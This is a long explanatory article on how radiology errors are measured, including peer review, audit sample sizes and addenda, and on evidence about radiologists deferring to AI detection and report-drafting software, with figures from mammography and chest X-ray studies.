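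The higher figure goes back to mass screening for tuberculosis in the 1940s. Researchers comparing four kinds of chest film to find the best one discovered that the readers differed from one another more than the films did, as Geijer and Geijer (2018) recount in *Added value of double reading in diagnostic radiology, a systematic review*. The American radiologist Henry Garland then studied readers' errors directly, but later accounts of his result differ. *Analysis of Perceptual Expertise in Radiology* reports that radiologists made errors on 33% of films that contained an abnormality, judged against a panel of experts. *Let us talk about mistakes* describes a 1959 study of 5,000 chest X-rays in which the discrepancy rate was 30% between readers and 21% when the same reader looked twice. Articles that cite Garland for a figure of about 30% may therefore mean either missed abnormalities or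 disagreement between readers.

The 4% and 30% error rates differ partly because the first is a share of all studies and the second is a share of abnormal ones. If 120 of 1,000 studies were abnormal and radiologists missed 30% of those, they would make 36 errors, or 3.6% of all studies, even with no false alarms. But if 400 of the 1,000 were abnormal, as they might be in a cancer hospital, the same miss rate would make 12% of all reports wrong, and routine audits seldom record a rate that high. The rest of the gap probably exists because researchers tend to choose difficult films and everyday reviewers are lenient.

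### What counts as the right answer

Brady lists studies that used several different references, and the results depend heavily on the choice.

| Images | Compared with | Result |
|---|---|---|
| Emergency X-rays | Another radiologist's reading | Major disagreement in 5–9% |
| Brain and spine CT and MRI | A specialist's second reading | Major discrepancy in 13%, minor in 21% |
| X-rays of the bowel | Examination with a camera | Average reader missed 30% of visible lesions |
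| Earlier chest X-rays of lung cancer patients | The later diagnosis | 40% of the cancers visible but unreported |

A second reader is the cheapest reference for checking a report, but also the least certain. In a study at Massachusetts General Hospital, three experienced radiologists re-read 60 abdominal CT scans without seeing the original reports. They had major disagreements with colleagues' reports 26% of the time and with their own 32% of the time. Specialists are a better reference but still make mistakes. In one American study that Geijer and Geijer include, the specialist's second opinion was more accurate than the original report in 84% of the cases that had independent evidence of the diagnosis. In the other 16% it was no more accurate, but a simple count of disagreements would have treated all of those cases as the first radiologist's errors.

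A biopsy can settle what a lesion is, but doctors seldom biopsy tissue that looked normal on the scan, so biopsies expose false alarms much better than misses. Later illness does reveal misses, but after a long wait, and the reviewer may already know the outcome. In a 1993 study in Brady's list, researchers reviewed the earlier mammograms of women who had since been diagnosed with breast cancer. Reviewers who did not know about the cancer found signs of it in 41% of the earlier images, while those who did know found signs in 75%. For about a third of these women, then, whether the first report counts as an error depends on what the reviewer had been told.

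The measured discrepancy rate also depends on how serious a discrepancy must be to count. The Nottingham residents' rate was 14.5% overall, but 1.8% for discrepancies that Dean and colleagues graded as major.

Geijer and Geijer found discrepancy rates from 0.4% to 22% in 46 studies of double reading outside screening. The lowest rate came from specialists' checks of emergency head CTs (four serious errors in 1,081 scans), and the highest from 773 cases that other hospitals had referred to a children's hospital. These rates can't be used to compare the radiologists' skill, because doctors refer the difficult cases and most emergency head scans are easier to read than a sick child's.

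### Errors of seeing and errors of interpretation

A radiologist makes a perceptual error by missing a spot in a patient's lung, and a cognitive error by seeing the spot but wrongly interpreting it as a scar. According to Brady's review, 60–80% of errors are perceptual.

A US Army medical centre gave a more detailed breakdown of 1,269 errors that its radiologists had discussed at case conferences over eight years. In 42% the radiologist left a visible abnormality out of the report. In another 22% the radiologist found one abnormality and stopped looking, and in 7% the finding lay outside the area of interest, often on the first or last image of a scan. These three types made up 71% of the errors, while faulty reasoning accounted for 9%. Colleagues choose which errors to bring to a conference, so memorable errors are overrepresented.

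Overlooked findings are easier to check than misjudged ones. A second reader who spots an overlooked tumour can point to it, which usually settles the matter, but whether a spot looks more like a scar or a cancer may stay in dispute until a biopsy or another scan. Similarly, detection software that marks a spot doesn't help a radiologist who has already seen it and misjudged it. In 6% of the errors on the army's list, the radiologist had relied uncritically on an earlier report and repeated its mistake, a problem that long predates drafting software.

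### RADPEER, step by step

Most American departments have measured their errors through peer review, in which radiologists check samples of each other's signed reports. The leading method was the American College of Radiology's RADPEER programme, which had more than 18,000 participating radiologists, according to Goldberg-Stein, Frigini and colleagues in *ACR RADPEER Committee White Paper with 2016 Updates*.

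Suppose the man with the cough has another chest X-ray three months later. The radiologist who reads it compares it with the previous image and report, as good practice requires, and can then score the old report. On the ACR's current scale, a 1 means the reviewer agrees with the old report. A 2 means an understandable miss, a diagnosis that a radiologist would not ordinarily be expected to make. A 3 means a radiologist should make the diagnosis most of the time. For a 2 or 3, the reviewer can add whether the discrepancy is likely to matter clinically. Most published results use an older scale with a fourth score, for diagnoses that a radiologist should almost always make.

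The reviewer submits the score through a website that identifies radiologists by number instead of name. The department head can see how each member compares with the group and with all participants. Departments commonly send the worst scores for further review.

This method misses patients who never have another scan or who have it elsewhere. The ACR sets no minimum number of reviews, and reviewers often choose the cases. Diagnostic Imaging reported that some radiologists avoid cherry-picking by taking the first two cases after lunch. According to *A workstation-integrated peer review quality assurance program* (O'Keeffe, Davis and Siminoski, 2013), reviewers often skip reviews when time is short, and probably skip the most complex cases first.

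O'Keeffe and her colleagues studied a group of clinics in Edmonton, Canada, where software picked cases at random for review. Ten reviewers left 24% of their assigned cases undone, and one left 74%. They agreed with the original report in 99.1% of the 1,705 cases they did review and gave a serious score to ten (0.6%). They recorded no disagreements among 385 mammograms.

Those results resemble what other departments reported. In the studies that O'Keeffe and her colleagues compared, reviewers gave some score of disagreement to 2.9–4.4% of reports, and on this measure the programme seems to confirm the familiar 3–5%. Reviewers gave serious scores to between 0.2% and 0.8% of reports in all but one study. The exception, at 3.0%, was a 1998 project in which a dedicated team of quality-control radiologists re-read more than 11,000 cases from six departments.

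Between 2002 and 2008, an American foundation had panels of academic radiologists review more than 12,600 reports by 42 radiologists in five practices. *Image Interpretation Discrepancy Rates Measured by External Peer Review* (2013) reports a significant error rate of 3.5%, excluding subtle misses and false alarms. These external reviewers, who weren't judging their own colleagues, recorded serious errors at least four times as often as most departments recorded among themselves, though the categories don't match RADPEER's exactly and the practices may have differed.

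### Why departments stopped trusting the scores

Reviewers often score the same error differently, so a radiologist's record depends partly on who reviews it. Leila Bender of the University of Washington and colleagues had 21 specialist radiologists use the RADPEER scale to score reports with known discrepancies. Their paper, *Interrater agreement in the evaluation of discrepant imaging findings*, reports a kappa of 0.11, where 0 means raters agree only as often as expected by chance and 1 means they always agree. Kappa rose to 0.20 when the researchers asked only whether a case fell among the scores that trigger further review. In 20 cases, the raters disagreed about whether there was a discrepancy.

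The scores also understate disagreement. One study that O'Keeffe and her colleagues cite compared the scores with reviewers' written comments and found criticisms of reports that had received full agreement. Reviewers have a reason to be lenient, since a 3 exposes a colleague to a committee, and that colleague may review their work next month.

*Optimizing Professional Practice Evaluation to Enable a Nonpunitive Learning Health System Approach* adds that score-based review almost never identified a poorly performing radiologist, and that participants didn't value it. The College, which invented the scoring, came to a similar view. Its *Bringing Peer Learning to Accreditation* reports that after nearly 20 years, nobody had shown that scoring improved radiologists' performance or measured it validly.

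Many departments have moved to peer learning instead. Radiologists submit cases that others could learn from, the original reader gets feedback, and the group discusses the cases without scoring anyone. Radiologists in departments that switched reported more errors, presumably because admitting one had fewer consequences. The College now accepts either method for accreditation. In 2026 it announced a successor to RADPEER that would combine the two.

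Advocates of the change admit that without scores, a department cannot use peer review to judge a physician's competence. The Stanford radiologist David Larson and his co-authors called this "an acceptable tradeoff", Health Imaging reported. The change also leaves a department without an error rate, because nobody knows how many reports the submitted cases came from. Even a department with a very good peer-learning programme could be unable to tell whether its reports got worse in the year it installed drafting software.

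### How many reports an audit needs

Suppose that department does want to know. Its reports were wrong 3% of the time before the software, and it wants to detect a rise to 4%. The usual formula for the number of reports to review in each period is

n = (1.96 + 0.84)² × [p₁(1 − p₁) + p₂(1 − p₂)] ÷ (p₁ − p₂)²

where p₁ and p₂ are the two error rates. The 1.96 limits the risk of announcing a difference that isn't there to 5%, and the 0.84 gives an 80% chance of detecting one that is. With 0.03 and 0.04, the formula gives 7.85 × 0.0675 ÷ 0.0001, or about 5,300 reports from before the change and another 5,300 from after it. Ten radiologists who each reviewed five reports a working day would need about ten months.

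That calculation assumes reviewers find every error. If they gave serious scores to only 0.4% of reports, as in one RADPEER study, detecting the same one-third increase would take about 41,000 reports in each period.

Audits of individual radiologists are even weaker. The foundation's panels reviewed 200 to 300 reports for each radiologist. A radiologist with nine errors in 250 reports has a measured error rate of 3.6%, but the true rate could plausibly be from 2% to 7%.

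Rare errors in reassuring results are the hardest to count. In the earlier breast-screening example, a software update raised the number of missed cancers from nine to 12 among roughly 9,000 women the software cleared. Detecting that change reliably would require following about 164,000 cleared women under each version, which is feasible for a national screening programme but not for a single hospital.

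### What addenda reveal

Hospitals already keep one record of errors in signed reports, the addenda that correct them. Huang, Wittbrodt and colleagues (2025) counted these addenda in *Efficiency and Quality of Generative AI–Assisted Radiograph Reporting*, a study at Northwestern's hospitals of software that drafts reports. Radiologists had corrected 16 of 11,980 X-ray reports written without the software (0.13%) and 17 of 11,980 written with it (0.14%).

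If 3–5% of the reports in each group were wrong, each group contained 360 to 600 errors, and seventeen corrections would account for 3–5% of those errors. X-rays may have a lower error rate than the general figure, and many discrepancies are too minor to correct. But an error leads to an addendum only if someone notices it, usually because the patient came back or a treating doctor questioned the report.

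The nearly identical counts are too small to support much of a conclusion, although the researchers took them to suggest that the quality of interpretation had not changed. By the same formula, a comparison of this size could reliably detect an increase in addenda only if the number rose from 16 to about 36. A moderate rise in errors would have gone unnoticed, particularly if nobody came across the new errors later.

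### When the reviewer sees the same AI output

Peer review depends on the reviewer being able to notice what the signer overlooked, which is less likely if both read the image with the same software marks or the same draft report.

In an invented example, 30 of every 1,000 signed reports contain a serious error before a department installs the software. Reviewers catch 21 of them, so the measured rate is 2.1%. After installation there are still 30 errors per 1,000, but most are now mistakes in the software's draft that the signer accepted. The reviewers see the same draft, and if it sways them as it swayed the signers, they might catch only nine. The measured rate would then fall to 0.9%, and the department would appear to have improved although its true error rate is still 3%.

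A reviewer who sees the software's marks is more likely to notice when the signer dismissed a correctly marked cancer. An audit that shows reviewers these marks would therefore find the errors radiologists made by overruling the software but miss many of those they made by agreeing with it.

A better audit would hide the software's output and the signed report until the reviewer had read the images, then compare all three readings. Researchers often use this method, but in clinical practice a second reader usually knows the first reader's conclusion, as Geijer and Geijer's survey of methods shows. Blind review also requires a full reading instead of a quick look at an old image. The most valuable reports to re-read are those the signer left as the software drafted them, because edits already show where the signer and software differed. For errors that neither a reviewer nor the software can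 detect on the image, the department has to rely on biopsies, later scans and cancer registries.

### Software that audits reports

Software can check reports much faster than colleagues can, but some of it checks only the text. Hartsock, Lam and colleagues (2026), in *Multi-Agent AI System for Radiology Report Structuring and Quality Assurance*, tested one such system on 638 CT reports by 15 radiologists at a cancer centre in Florida. The system looks for contradictions, such as a finding described on the left side but listed on the right in the impression, for anatomy that doesn't fit the patient's sex, and for urgent findings with no record that anyone told the treating doctor.

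The system flagged 90 reports, or 14.1%, mostly for mismatches within the text. Two radiologists then checked 45 reports. They agreed that the system had correctly identified a mismatch in 27 and raised a false alarm in five, and they disagreed with each other about three. One flag was wrong because the system mistook a research coordinator's name for the patient's. Only four of the 45 were reports the system had not flagged, so the test provides almost no evidence of how many mistakes it missed.

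Catching these errors is useful, since a surgeon could act on the wrong side. But the system never examines the images, so the man's report would pass if it described an old scar in both the findings and the impression. Drafting software may also write more consistent text than a tired radiologist, so a text audit might flag less in its drafts even if they missed as many tumours.

Nina Kottler, a radiologist and the chief medical AI officer of Mosaic Clinical Technologies, suggests auditing the signers' behaviour instead. If software is right 95% of the time and a radiologist accepts its result 99 times out of 100, she told Knowable Magazine, someone should talk to that radiologist. In a typical 100 cases, the radiologist must have accepted at least four wrong results. This check needs only the software's logs and a reliable estimate of its accuracy, which has to come from the slower kinds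 of audit. It cannot show that a radiologist who accepts 95 results out of 100 is catching the software's errors, because the five rejected results may have been correct.

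## Do radiologists catch the AI's mistakes?

Experiments can measure how many of the software's errors radiologists miss, because the researchers know which suggestions are wrong. In recent experiments, even experienced radiologists followed many wrong suggestions. When one group used the software, they found little more than half as many of the cancers it had overlooked as they had found without it.

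### Two kinds of error

Roy, Rashid and Mia (2026), in *Source-Dependent Deference in Medical Imaging Agents Under Falsified Findings*, divide automation bias into the two standard types of error. An omission error is missing something because the software did not flag it, and a commission error is giving up a correct judgement to follow wrong advice.

A radiologist makes an omission error if detection software leaves the spot in the coughing man's lung unmarked and the radiologist, reassured, overlooks it. Ordering a CT scan because the software marked a normal blood vessel as a nodule is a commission error. The scan will probably expose the commission error within days, while the omission error may stay hidden until the man falls ill. The distinction is less clear with drafting software, because a draft that reads "no nodules" both fails to flag the spot and gives the radiologist wrong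 advice.

A radiologist who agrees with the software's wrong reading might have made the same mistake alone, so agreement does not prove bias. To measure the software's effect, researchers need to know how the same radiologists, or similar ones, read the same images without it. Some of the best-known experiments lack that comparison.

### The Cologne experiment

*Automation Bias in Mammography* (Dratsch, Chen and colleagues, 2023) reports an experiment in which 27 radiologists read 50 mammograms, each with a suggested category that they were told came from an AI system. The categories were from BI-RADS, the standard scale for breast images, on which 1 means a normal image and 5 means cancer is very likely. The researchers had chosen the suggestions themselves. The first ten were all correct, which gave the radiologists a reason to trust the system, and 12 of the other 40 were wrong.

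| Experience | Radiologists | Correct when the suggestion was right | Correct when it was wrong |
|---|---|---|---|
| Inexperienced | 11 | 79.7% | 19.8% |
| Moderately experienced | 11 | 81.3% | 24.8% |
| Very experienced | 5 | 82.3% | 45.5% |

The typical inexperienced radiologist gave the right category to only two or three of the 12 mammograms with wrong suggestions. The very experienced radiologists, who averaged more than 15 years of practice according to RSNA's *AI Bias May Impair Radiologist Accuracy on Mammogram* (2023), got five or six right. Inexperienced radiologists were also more likely than the others to follow a suggestion that overstated the danger, which in a screening programme would mean recalling more healthy women.

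The gap between the last two columns does not measure the size of the bias. Diagnostic Imaging reported that the researchers acknowledged they had not tested the radiologists without the system, so some of the 12 mammograms may have been hard to categorise. The test also measured agreement on a category, not cancers found. Confusing categories 1 and 2 would make no difference to a patient, because both mean that nothing looks suspicious.

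The error rate was unrealistic too. Few hospitals would keep software that was wrong on three in ten mammograms, so radiologists in practice would see far fewer wrong suggestions. They might also be less prepared for them, because people have little reason to look for mistakes in software that is nearly always right. The laboratory setting could also exaggerate the bias, since no woman's treatment depended on the answers and no radiologist would have to defend them.

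Clinicians may be misled by wrong advice from people as well as from AI. Roy and his colleagues describe an experiment by Susanne Gaube and others in which clinicians received advice labelled as coming from either an AI or a human expert. Wrong advice reduced their accuracy with either label. A resident's mistaken draft might therefore mislead a consultant in the same way as an AI's.

### What the older software did

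Radiologists had met the problem long before with computer-aided detection (CAD) software, which Medicare paid extra for from 2001. In a 2004 experiment, readers missed more cancers when the software failed to mark them than when they read without it. *The impact of AI suggestions on radiologists' decisions* (Rezazade Mehrizi, Mol and colleagues, 2023) cites another study in which CAD helped readers with cancers that were fairly easy to see but made them worse at the difficult ones. Researchers attributed the loss to radiologists relying on the software when they were unsure, which is when a missing mark would mislead them most.

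An average can hide losses among the best readers. In an analysis that Roy and his colleagues cite, CAD raised the sensitivity of the weakest readers by 1.6 percentage points and lowered that of the six best by 14.5 points. The best readers had more to lose because they could find cancers that the software could not. This result seems at odds with the Cologne experiment, where the most experienced radiologists were best at resisting wrong suggestions, but years of practice are not the same as skill at telling cancers from healthy tissue.

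CAD also failed in ordinary clinics. Joshua Fenton and colleagues compared American community clinics that had installed it with clinics that had not, and found that those with CAD did more biopsies without finding significantly more cancers. Overall accuracy was 0.871 with CAD and 0.919 without it, on a scale where 0.5 is guessing and 1 is perfect. Clinics chose whether to install CAD, so other differences between them may explain part of the gap, but those differences are unlikely to have hidden a large benefit.

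The findings on CAD are of little use for judging how accurate today's software is. *Developing, Purchasing, Implementing and Monitoring AI Tools in Radiology* (Brady, Allen et al., 2024), a joint statement by five radiology societies, explains that engineers manually defined the shapes and textures CAD looked for, while current programs learn them from large collections of images. The radiologists reading the images have not changed, however, and software that makes fewer errors could leave them less alert to those that remain.

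### When a commercial product misses a cancer

*Automation bias in action* (Taib, Partridge and colleagues, 2026) is the best recent test of omission errors, and it used a commercial program made by the Korean company Lunit. Its ten readers had a median of 14 years' experience and came from England's breast-screening programme, where specially trained radiographers as well as doctors read mammograms. Each read 60 cases alone and then, six weeks later, read the same cases with the program. The researchers deliberately included 14 cancers that the program had missed and 14 healthy women whom it had wrongly marked. They confirmed the true answers by pathology or three years of follow-up.

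On the 14 cancers the program had missed, the readers' median sensitivity fell from 71% (about ten cancers) when they read alone to 39% (five or six) when they used the program. Memory of the cases from the first round is unlikely to explain the drop, because it should have made the second round easier.

The readers did not follow the program's false alarms in the same way. Reading alone, they correctly cleared only 21% of the healthy women the program had wrongly marked, so these images were evidently confusing. With the program, they cleared 39%. The program gives each mark a suspicion score from 0 to 100, and a low score may have reassured the readers more than the mark alarmed them. In one example from AuntMinnie's *Incorrect AI suggestions influence reader performance on mammography*, the highest score on a healthy woman's mammogram was 35. Six of the ten readers marked something suspicious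 on it when reading alone, but only two did with the program.

When the program had missed a cancer, eye tracking showed that readers fixed their eyes on points in the image slightly less often than before (0.44 times a second, down from 0.47). This drop is small compared with the fall in sensitivity, so some readers may have looked at the cancer and dismissed it because the program had not marked it. A 2025 study led by Jessie Gommers, described in AuntMinnie's *AI helps radiologists focus on lesions more than entire breast on mammo*, also found that radiologists with AI spent more time on marked areas and less on the rest of the breast, yet their accuracy improved. Narrower attention is therefore not harmful in itself, but it becomes harmful when the cancer lies outside the marks.

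A Swedish experiment with another version of Lunit's software had a similar result among specialists. In *Reader bias in breast cancer screening related to cancer prevalence* (Al-Bazzaz, Janicijevic and Strand, 2024), three breast radiologists, working in pairs, read the mammograms of 758 women, half of whom had developed cancer within two years. They read them all without the software and then, six weeks later, with it. Sensitivity fell from 81% to 75%, and specificity rose from 67% to 86%. With the software, the radiologists cleared 71 more healthy women and missed 23 more cancers.

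Between the two rounds, individual readers switched from flagging a mammogram to clearing it 168 times, and from clearing to flagging only six times. The woman had cancer in 57 of those 168 cases. Radiologists most often withdrew a flag when they had seen only a subtle sign, such as a slight distortion of the tissue, and seldom did so when they had rated the image highly suspicious. Nobody repeated the reading without the software, so ordinary day-to-day variation may account for some of the reversals, but it would not produce 28 times as many in one direction as in the other.

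The Swedish study also compared these readings with the original ones, from routine screening between 2010 and 2013. The original radiologists found 61% of the same cancers and correctly cleared 98% of the healthy women. The experimental readers, even without the software, found far more cancers and raised far more false alarms. The researchers think these readers noticed how common cancer was in the test and unconsciously became quicker to suspect it. This prevalence effect is a reason to doubt that laboratory results carry over to the clinic, because readers who see cancer in half their cases are probably more alert than a radiologist approving thousands of normal drafts in a row.

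Second readers, too, may repeat the AI's mistakes. In *Human–AI interaction in a cancer-enriched double-reading breast screening cohort*, AI and radiologists caught nearly the same share of cancers when they read first, 83.6% and 84.3%. After a second reader made the final decision, that share rose to 90.7% when a radiologist had read first but only 85.2% when the AI had. Either the second readers deferred more to the AI, or the cancers it missed were harder for anyone to see.

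### Trainees, radiographers and students

Researchers have also tested many people who would not normally sign a radiology report. The results show how inexperience affects deference to the AI, but they cannot replace evidence about qualified radiologists.

In *Automation bias in AI-assisted detection of cerebral aneurysms on time-of-flight MR angiography*, nine readers looked for bulges in the arteries of the brain, and the software gave false alarms on some scans. Inexperienced readers rated 63% of these scans as unremarkable without the software, but only 23% when they saw its false alarms. Very experienced readers rated them unremarkable equally often with and without the false alarms. Each group read only 30 such scans, so the comparison is suggestive at best.

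Radiology residents can gain from the software as well. Cîrlig, Olaru and colleagues (2026), in *The Impact of Artificial Intelligence on BI-RADS Classification and Diagnostic Confidence*, had ten residents in Romania rate breast images alone and then reconsider their ratings four weeks later with AI. The residents changed 9.7% of their ratings, and the share of suspicious findings they identified rose from 72.0% to 82.3%. But "suspicious" meant that two experts had agreed on the category, not that a biopsy had found cancer, and no comparison group reread the images without AI. The experiment also included no planted AI errors, so it measured how much the AI helped residents more than how readily they deferred to it.

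Another 2026 study, *The Influence of Large Language Model-Generated Artificial Intelligence Risk Estimates*, gave residents wrong estimates of cancer risk from a language model. In 19.4% of the cases they had categorised correctly, the residents still changed the patient's management to follow the wrong estimate. A check of the categories alone would not detect this commission error. For example, a resident could correctly categorise a lump as probably harmless and then send the woman for a biopsy because of the program's estimate.

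Rainey, Bond and colleagues (2025), in *The impact of AI feedback on the accuracy of diagnosis*, tested 40 radiographers and 54 radiography students on X-rays of arms and hands. The study is directly relevant to sign-off in Britain, where radiographers sign many X-ray reports. The AI was right on only 12 of the 21 examinations. Its advice improved accuracy in general but not when the AI was wrong, and it did not help the students with X-rays that showed an abnormality. Each participant read only three examinations, online.

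The choice of reference answers can create or hide signs of deference to the AI, just as it can affect error rates. For *Ground Truth Bias in AI-Assisted Medical Annotation* (November 2026), Baltay, Ilcsik and Borbély asked 51 Hungarian high-school students to look for arthritis in 50 knee X-rays with and without an AI program. The program had learned from the labels of a public collection, and the researchers first scored the students against labels from that collection. If those labels wrongly called a type of knee healthy, the program would have learned the same mistake, and a student who copied it would be scored as correct.

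Scored against the public labels, the students' accuracy rose from 60.4% to 65.3% with the AI. A radiologist and two residents then regraded the X-rays and judged 23 of the 50 too ambiguous to label. On the remaining 27, accuracy rose only from 78.4% to 80.8%, which could easily be chance. The new graders often disagreed, so their labels are not clearly better than the public ones, and teenagers' results are not evidence about radiologists. But uncertain labels could affect any experiment scored against expert opinion, including the Cologne one. The English and Swedish experiments are less exposed because they used biopsies and later diagnoses to determine who had cancer.

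### Evidence from routine practice

No large study appears to have measured how often signing radiologists defer to wrong AI output on real patients. In the clearest documented case of deference in practice, radiologists at The Radiology Group took seconds to approve reports drafted by human contractors. That case does not show how often they let errors through.

The ScreenTrustCAD trial at a Stockholm hospital gives a partial view of AI in daily use. Lunit's software read the mammograms of about 55,000 women as an independent third reader beside two radiologists. According to the trade publication DOTmed, clinicians recalled 4.6% of the women whom only the AI had flagged, 14.2% of those whom only one radiologist had flagged, and 57.2% of those whom both radiologists had flagged. The radiologists clearly did not approve the software's flags automatically, and they may have dismissed some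 correct ones. AuntMinnie's *Do radiologists trust mammography AI software?* adds that the trial's initial results raised concerns that radiologists agreed too often with wrong flags and too rarely with correct ones. The recall figures cover only cases that were flagged, and the English experiment suggests that the greater danger is when the software fails to flag a cancer.

The strongest evidence on the other side comes from MASAI, a randomised trial that assigned nearly 106,000 Swedish women to have their mammograms read either with AI support or by the usual two radiologists. Sánchez (2026), in *Augmentation or erosion?*, a review of AI's effects on physicians' reasoning, reports that the AI-supported readers found 6.4 cancers per 1,000 women, compared with 5.0 in the usual arrangement. If they had been overlooking many cancers that the software had not flagged, more women should have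 been diagnosed between screening rounds. The rate of such cancers was 1.55 per 1,000 with AI and 1.76 without, which met the trial's criterion for being no worse.

MASAI shows that the benefit of using AI in that programme outweighed any harm from radiologists deferring to it. It does not show how many of the software's misses the radiologists caught, and a programme can benefit overall even if its radiologists catch almost none. Sánchez concludes that the evidence of harm from relying on AI comes from single studies or weak designs and cannot establish how large or lasting the harm is. That is a fair description of the mammography experiments, although the English and Swedish ones found effects in the same direction.

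Radiologists who use AI routinely could also gradually lose skill, and would then catch fewer of the software's errors even when they tried to check it. In a colonoscopy study that Sánchez reviews, doctors found precancerous growths in 28.4% of examinations before detection software was introduced. After they had used it routinely, they found them in 22.4% of the examinations they did without it. The study compared two periods and had no control group.

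### Which remedies change what readers do

Rezazade Mehrizi and colleagues tested whether radiologists are better at spotting the AI's bad reasoning when the software explains itself. In their online experiment, 92 radiologists rated 15 mammography examinations with the help of AI suggestions, eight of which were wrong out of 30. One group saw only the suggestions. Another could also open a heat map, a coloured overlay of the areas that supposedly mattered most, and a third could see the map and a list of the image's features. In all three groups, the radiologists tended to follow the suggestions, whether right or wrong.

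A smaller study in Milan had a more hopeful result. Pesapane, Latronico and colleagues, in *Evaluating Cognitive Biases in AI-Assisted Mammography Interpretation*, tested six breast radiologists on 200 mammograms and secretly shifted 30% of a real program's recommendations by one category. When the advice came first, the radiologists followed it in 36.1% of the altered cases. With heat maps, the rate fell to about 17%. The study's design may partly explain the drop. If the maps reflected the program's original output, they would have conflicted with the altered advice and given the radiologists a clue that a genuine error would not. The Dutch and German team's maps had the opposite weakness, since a senior radiologist drew them by hand. Explanations may help some readers with some errors, but six radiologists at one centre are too few to outweigh 92.

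Pesapane warns in *What should we teach radiology residents now that the algorithm reads too?* that a heat map can make a wrong assessment more convincing.

General warnings, which don't identify which results are wrong, have done little to help doctors catch AI's mistakes. In a second part of their experiment, Rezazade Mehrizi and colleagues showed some radiologists a video about the limits of medical AI before they began, but wrong suggestions still influenced them. According to *Responsible Use of Artificial Intelligence Tools in Imaging Reporting*, clinicians reading chest X-rays followed incorrect AI advice even after being told that the system was unreliable. Sánchez cites a trial in which a model's errors still misled physicians trained to use AI.

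Pesapane's first recommendation is that radiologists read the images before seeing the AI's output, as the easiest protection against anchoring on its answer. His own team's results support this only weakly. Radiologists who formed an opinion before seeing the advice still switched to the wrong recommendation in 61 of the 180 altered cases (33.9%), compared with 65 of 180 when the advice came first, according to AuntMinnieEurope's *AI can mislead radiologists*. Older research on CAD is more favourable to reading first, since poor software did more damage when its marks were on the screen from the start. Reading first also leaves a record of what the radiologist thought unaided. In the mock-jury study described earlier, it considerably reduced blame for a missed brain bleed, so for now there is better evidence that it protects radiologists than that it protects patients.

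Dratsch suggested showing readers how confident the software is in each result. In Rainey's experiment, the AI gave its confidence as a percentage, but this did not help readers when the AI was wrong. A confidence score is also little use for a cancer the software misses, because there is no mark to attach the score to.

Researchers have tested showing the software's overall error rate to mock jurors, but apparently not to radiologists at work. Showing it to radiologists could backfire. In the breast-screening example, only about one reassuring result in 1,000 is wrong, and a radiologist who learned this might reasonably spend less time on those mammograms. Knowing where the software tends to fail, as in the earlier case of spots behind the heart, would probably help more.

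The English team suggests changing the software rather than the reader. If people reject false marks more easily than they notice missing ones, vendors could set the program to mark less suspicious areas so that it overlooks fewer cancers. This would add reading time and false alarms. AuntMinnie reported that readers took 25 seconds over cases with no marks and 34 seconds over cases with four or more. False alarms easily swayed the inexperienced readers in the Cologne and aneurysm experiments, so the adjustment suits experienced breast readers better than residents on a night shift.

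In the press release, Dratsch also proposed making users feel accountable for their own decisions as a possible safeguard, but his experiment did not test this. Radiologists who sign reports are already accountable, and the law often gives them a reason to agree with the software, so accountability might make them check more carefully or make them more reluctant to overrule it.

**Planting known errors** would test readers during ordinary work. A hospital could occasionally insert a case with a wrong draft, record whether the radiologist corrected it, and then reveal the answer. The mammography experiments show that readers do not easily spot such cases, but they measured deference and did not try to reduce it. The Swedish prevalence effect gives some reason to expect that readers would be more alert if they saw errors more often.

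Suppose a radiologist signs 100 reassuring AI drafts a day, and one in 1,000 is wrong. The radiologist would see a real error about once every ten working days, and usually nobody would find out whether it was caught. If the department planted two errors a day, the workload would rise by 2% and the radiologist would face about 440 tests in a working year. If the radiologist caught 60% of them, the department would know the true rate to within about five percentage points. Ordinary peer review cannot provide such an estimate. The hospital would have to keep planted reports out of patients' records. It should also expect more false alarms, since the Swedish readers who found more cancers when their list contained many also flagged many more healthy women.

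## Does AI save reading time, and does time pressure weaken the check?

Some protections against automation bias, such as reading the images before seeing the AI's output, take extra time. Hospitals buy AI largely to save time, so a department may drop these protections. How much time the AI saves, and whether the saving weakens the check, both depend on which part of the radiologist's work the AI shortens.

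### Where the time goes

Suppose a radiologist spends three minutes on the chest X-ray of the man with the cough. The timings below are invented, but every report has these four parts.

| Part of the work | Seconds | AI that could shorten it |
|---|---|---|
| Looking at the new and old images | 90 | Detection software, if the radiologist searches less because of its marks |
| Deciding what the findings mean | 20 | Diagnosis aids and measurement software |
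| Dictating the report | 50 | Drafting software |
| Correcting the text and signing | 20 | Drafting software, if its text needs fewer corrections |

Radiologists can spend less time dictating without harming the patient, provided they still check the draft report against the images, but spending less time looking at the images could cause them to miss the software's mistakes.

Curtis Langlotz, a Stanford radiologist and past president of the Radiological Society of North America, said in *Can AI Solve Radiology's Efficiency Crisis?* (Imaging Technology News, 2026) that detection and triage tools can slow radiologists down because someone has to sort the true detections from the false ones.

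Triage software shortens the wait before a radiologist reads the image, which is a separate benefit from faster reading. At Northwestern's hospitals near Chicago, Huang and colleagues ran a program in the background on 97,651 X-rays to find unexpected collapsed lungs that needed urgent attention. It flagged 24 of the 33 cases that met their criteria. The program typically took less than half a minute after the examination to flag a case, while radiologists typically took about 25 minutes to alert the treating team. One emergency patient with a large collapsed lung had already gone home and was called back six hours later. An alert could have helped that patient without any radiologist reading faster.

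### Drafts at Northwestern and in Singapore

The Northwestern team also timed radiologists who used drafting software between November 2023 and April 2024. The software drafted a report within seconds of the X-ray, and radiologists could edit the draft instead of dictating. The researchers compared 11,980 of these reports with 11,980 that the same radiologists had written just before they first used the software. The average time fell by 15.5%, from 189.2 to 159.8 seconds, though the true saving could plausibly be anywhere from 8 to 51 seconds. Radiologists without the software did not get faster over the same period, so a general speed-up is an unlikely explanation.

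The study was not randomised, and radiologists could choose when to use a draft. If they used drafts more often for simpler X-rays, the time saving would look larger than it was. Several of the researchers hold or have applied for patents, some of which are licensed to Northwestern.

The radiologists seem to have worked on the drafts. In a typical chest report they changed the equivalent of three words for every ten the software wrote, and in other X-ray reports about six for every ten, though some of these edits were probably matters of style. Colleagues who did not know which reports had started as drafts rated 800 reports and found no difference in accuracy. The number of addenda also hardly changed, but both measures miss errors that nobody notices.

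Faster dictation alone could plausibly explain a saving of 29 seconds, but the results from Singapore are harder to explain that way. In *Impact of AI-Triaged Worklists and AI-Assisted Report Generation on Radiology Turnaround Times* (2026), Sridharan, Png and colleagues had eight experienced radiologists report 1,054 chest X-rays without AI and then, after a four-week break, the same X-rays with it. With AI, the software listed each suspected finding with a heat map and a probability. The radiologist accepted or rejected each one, and the accepted findings went into a report template. The median time fell from two minutes to 32 seconds. For X-rays that the software classed as normal, it fell from two minutes to 12 seconds.

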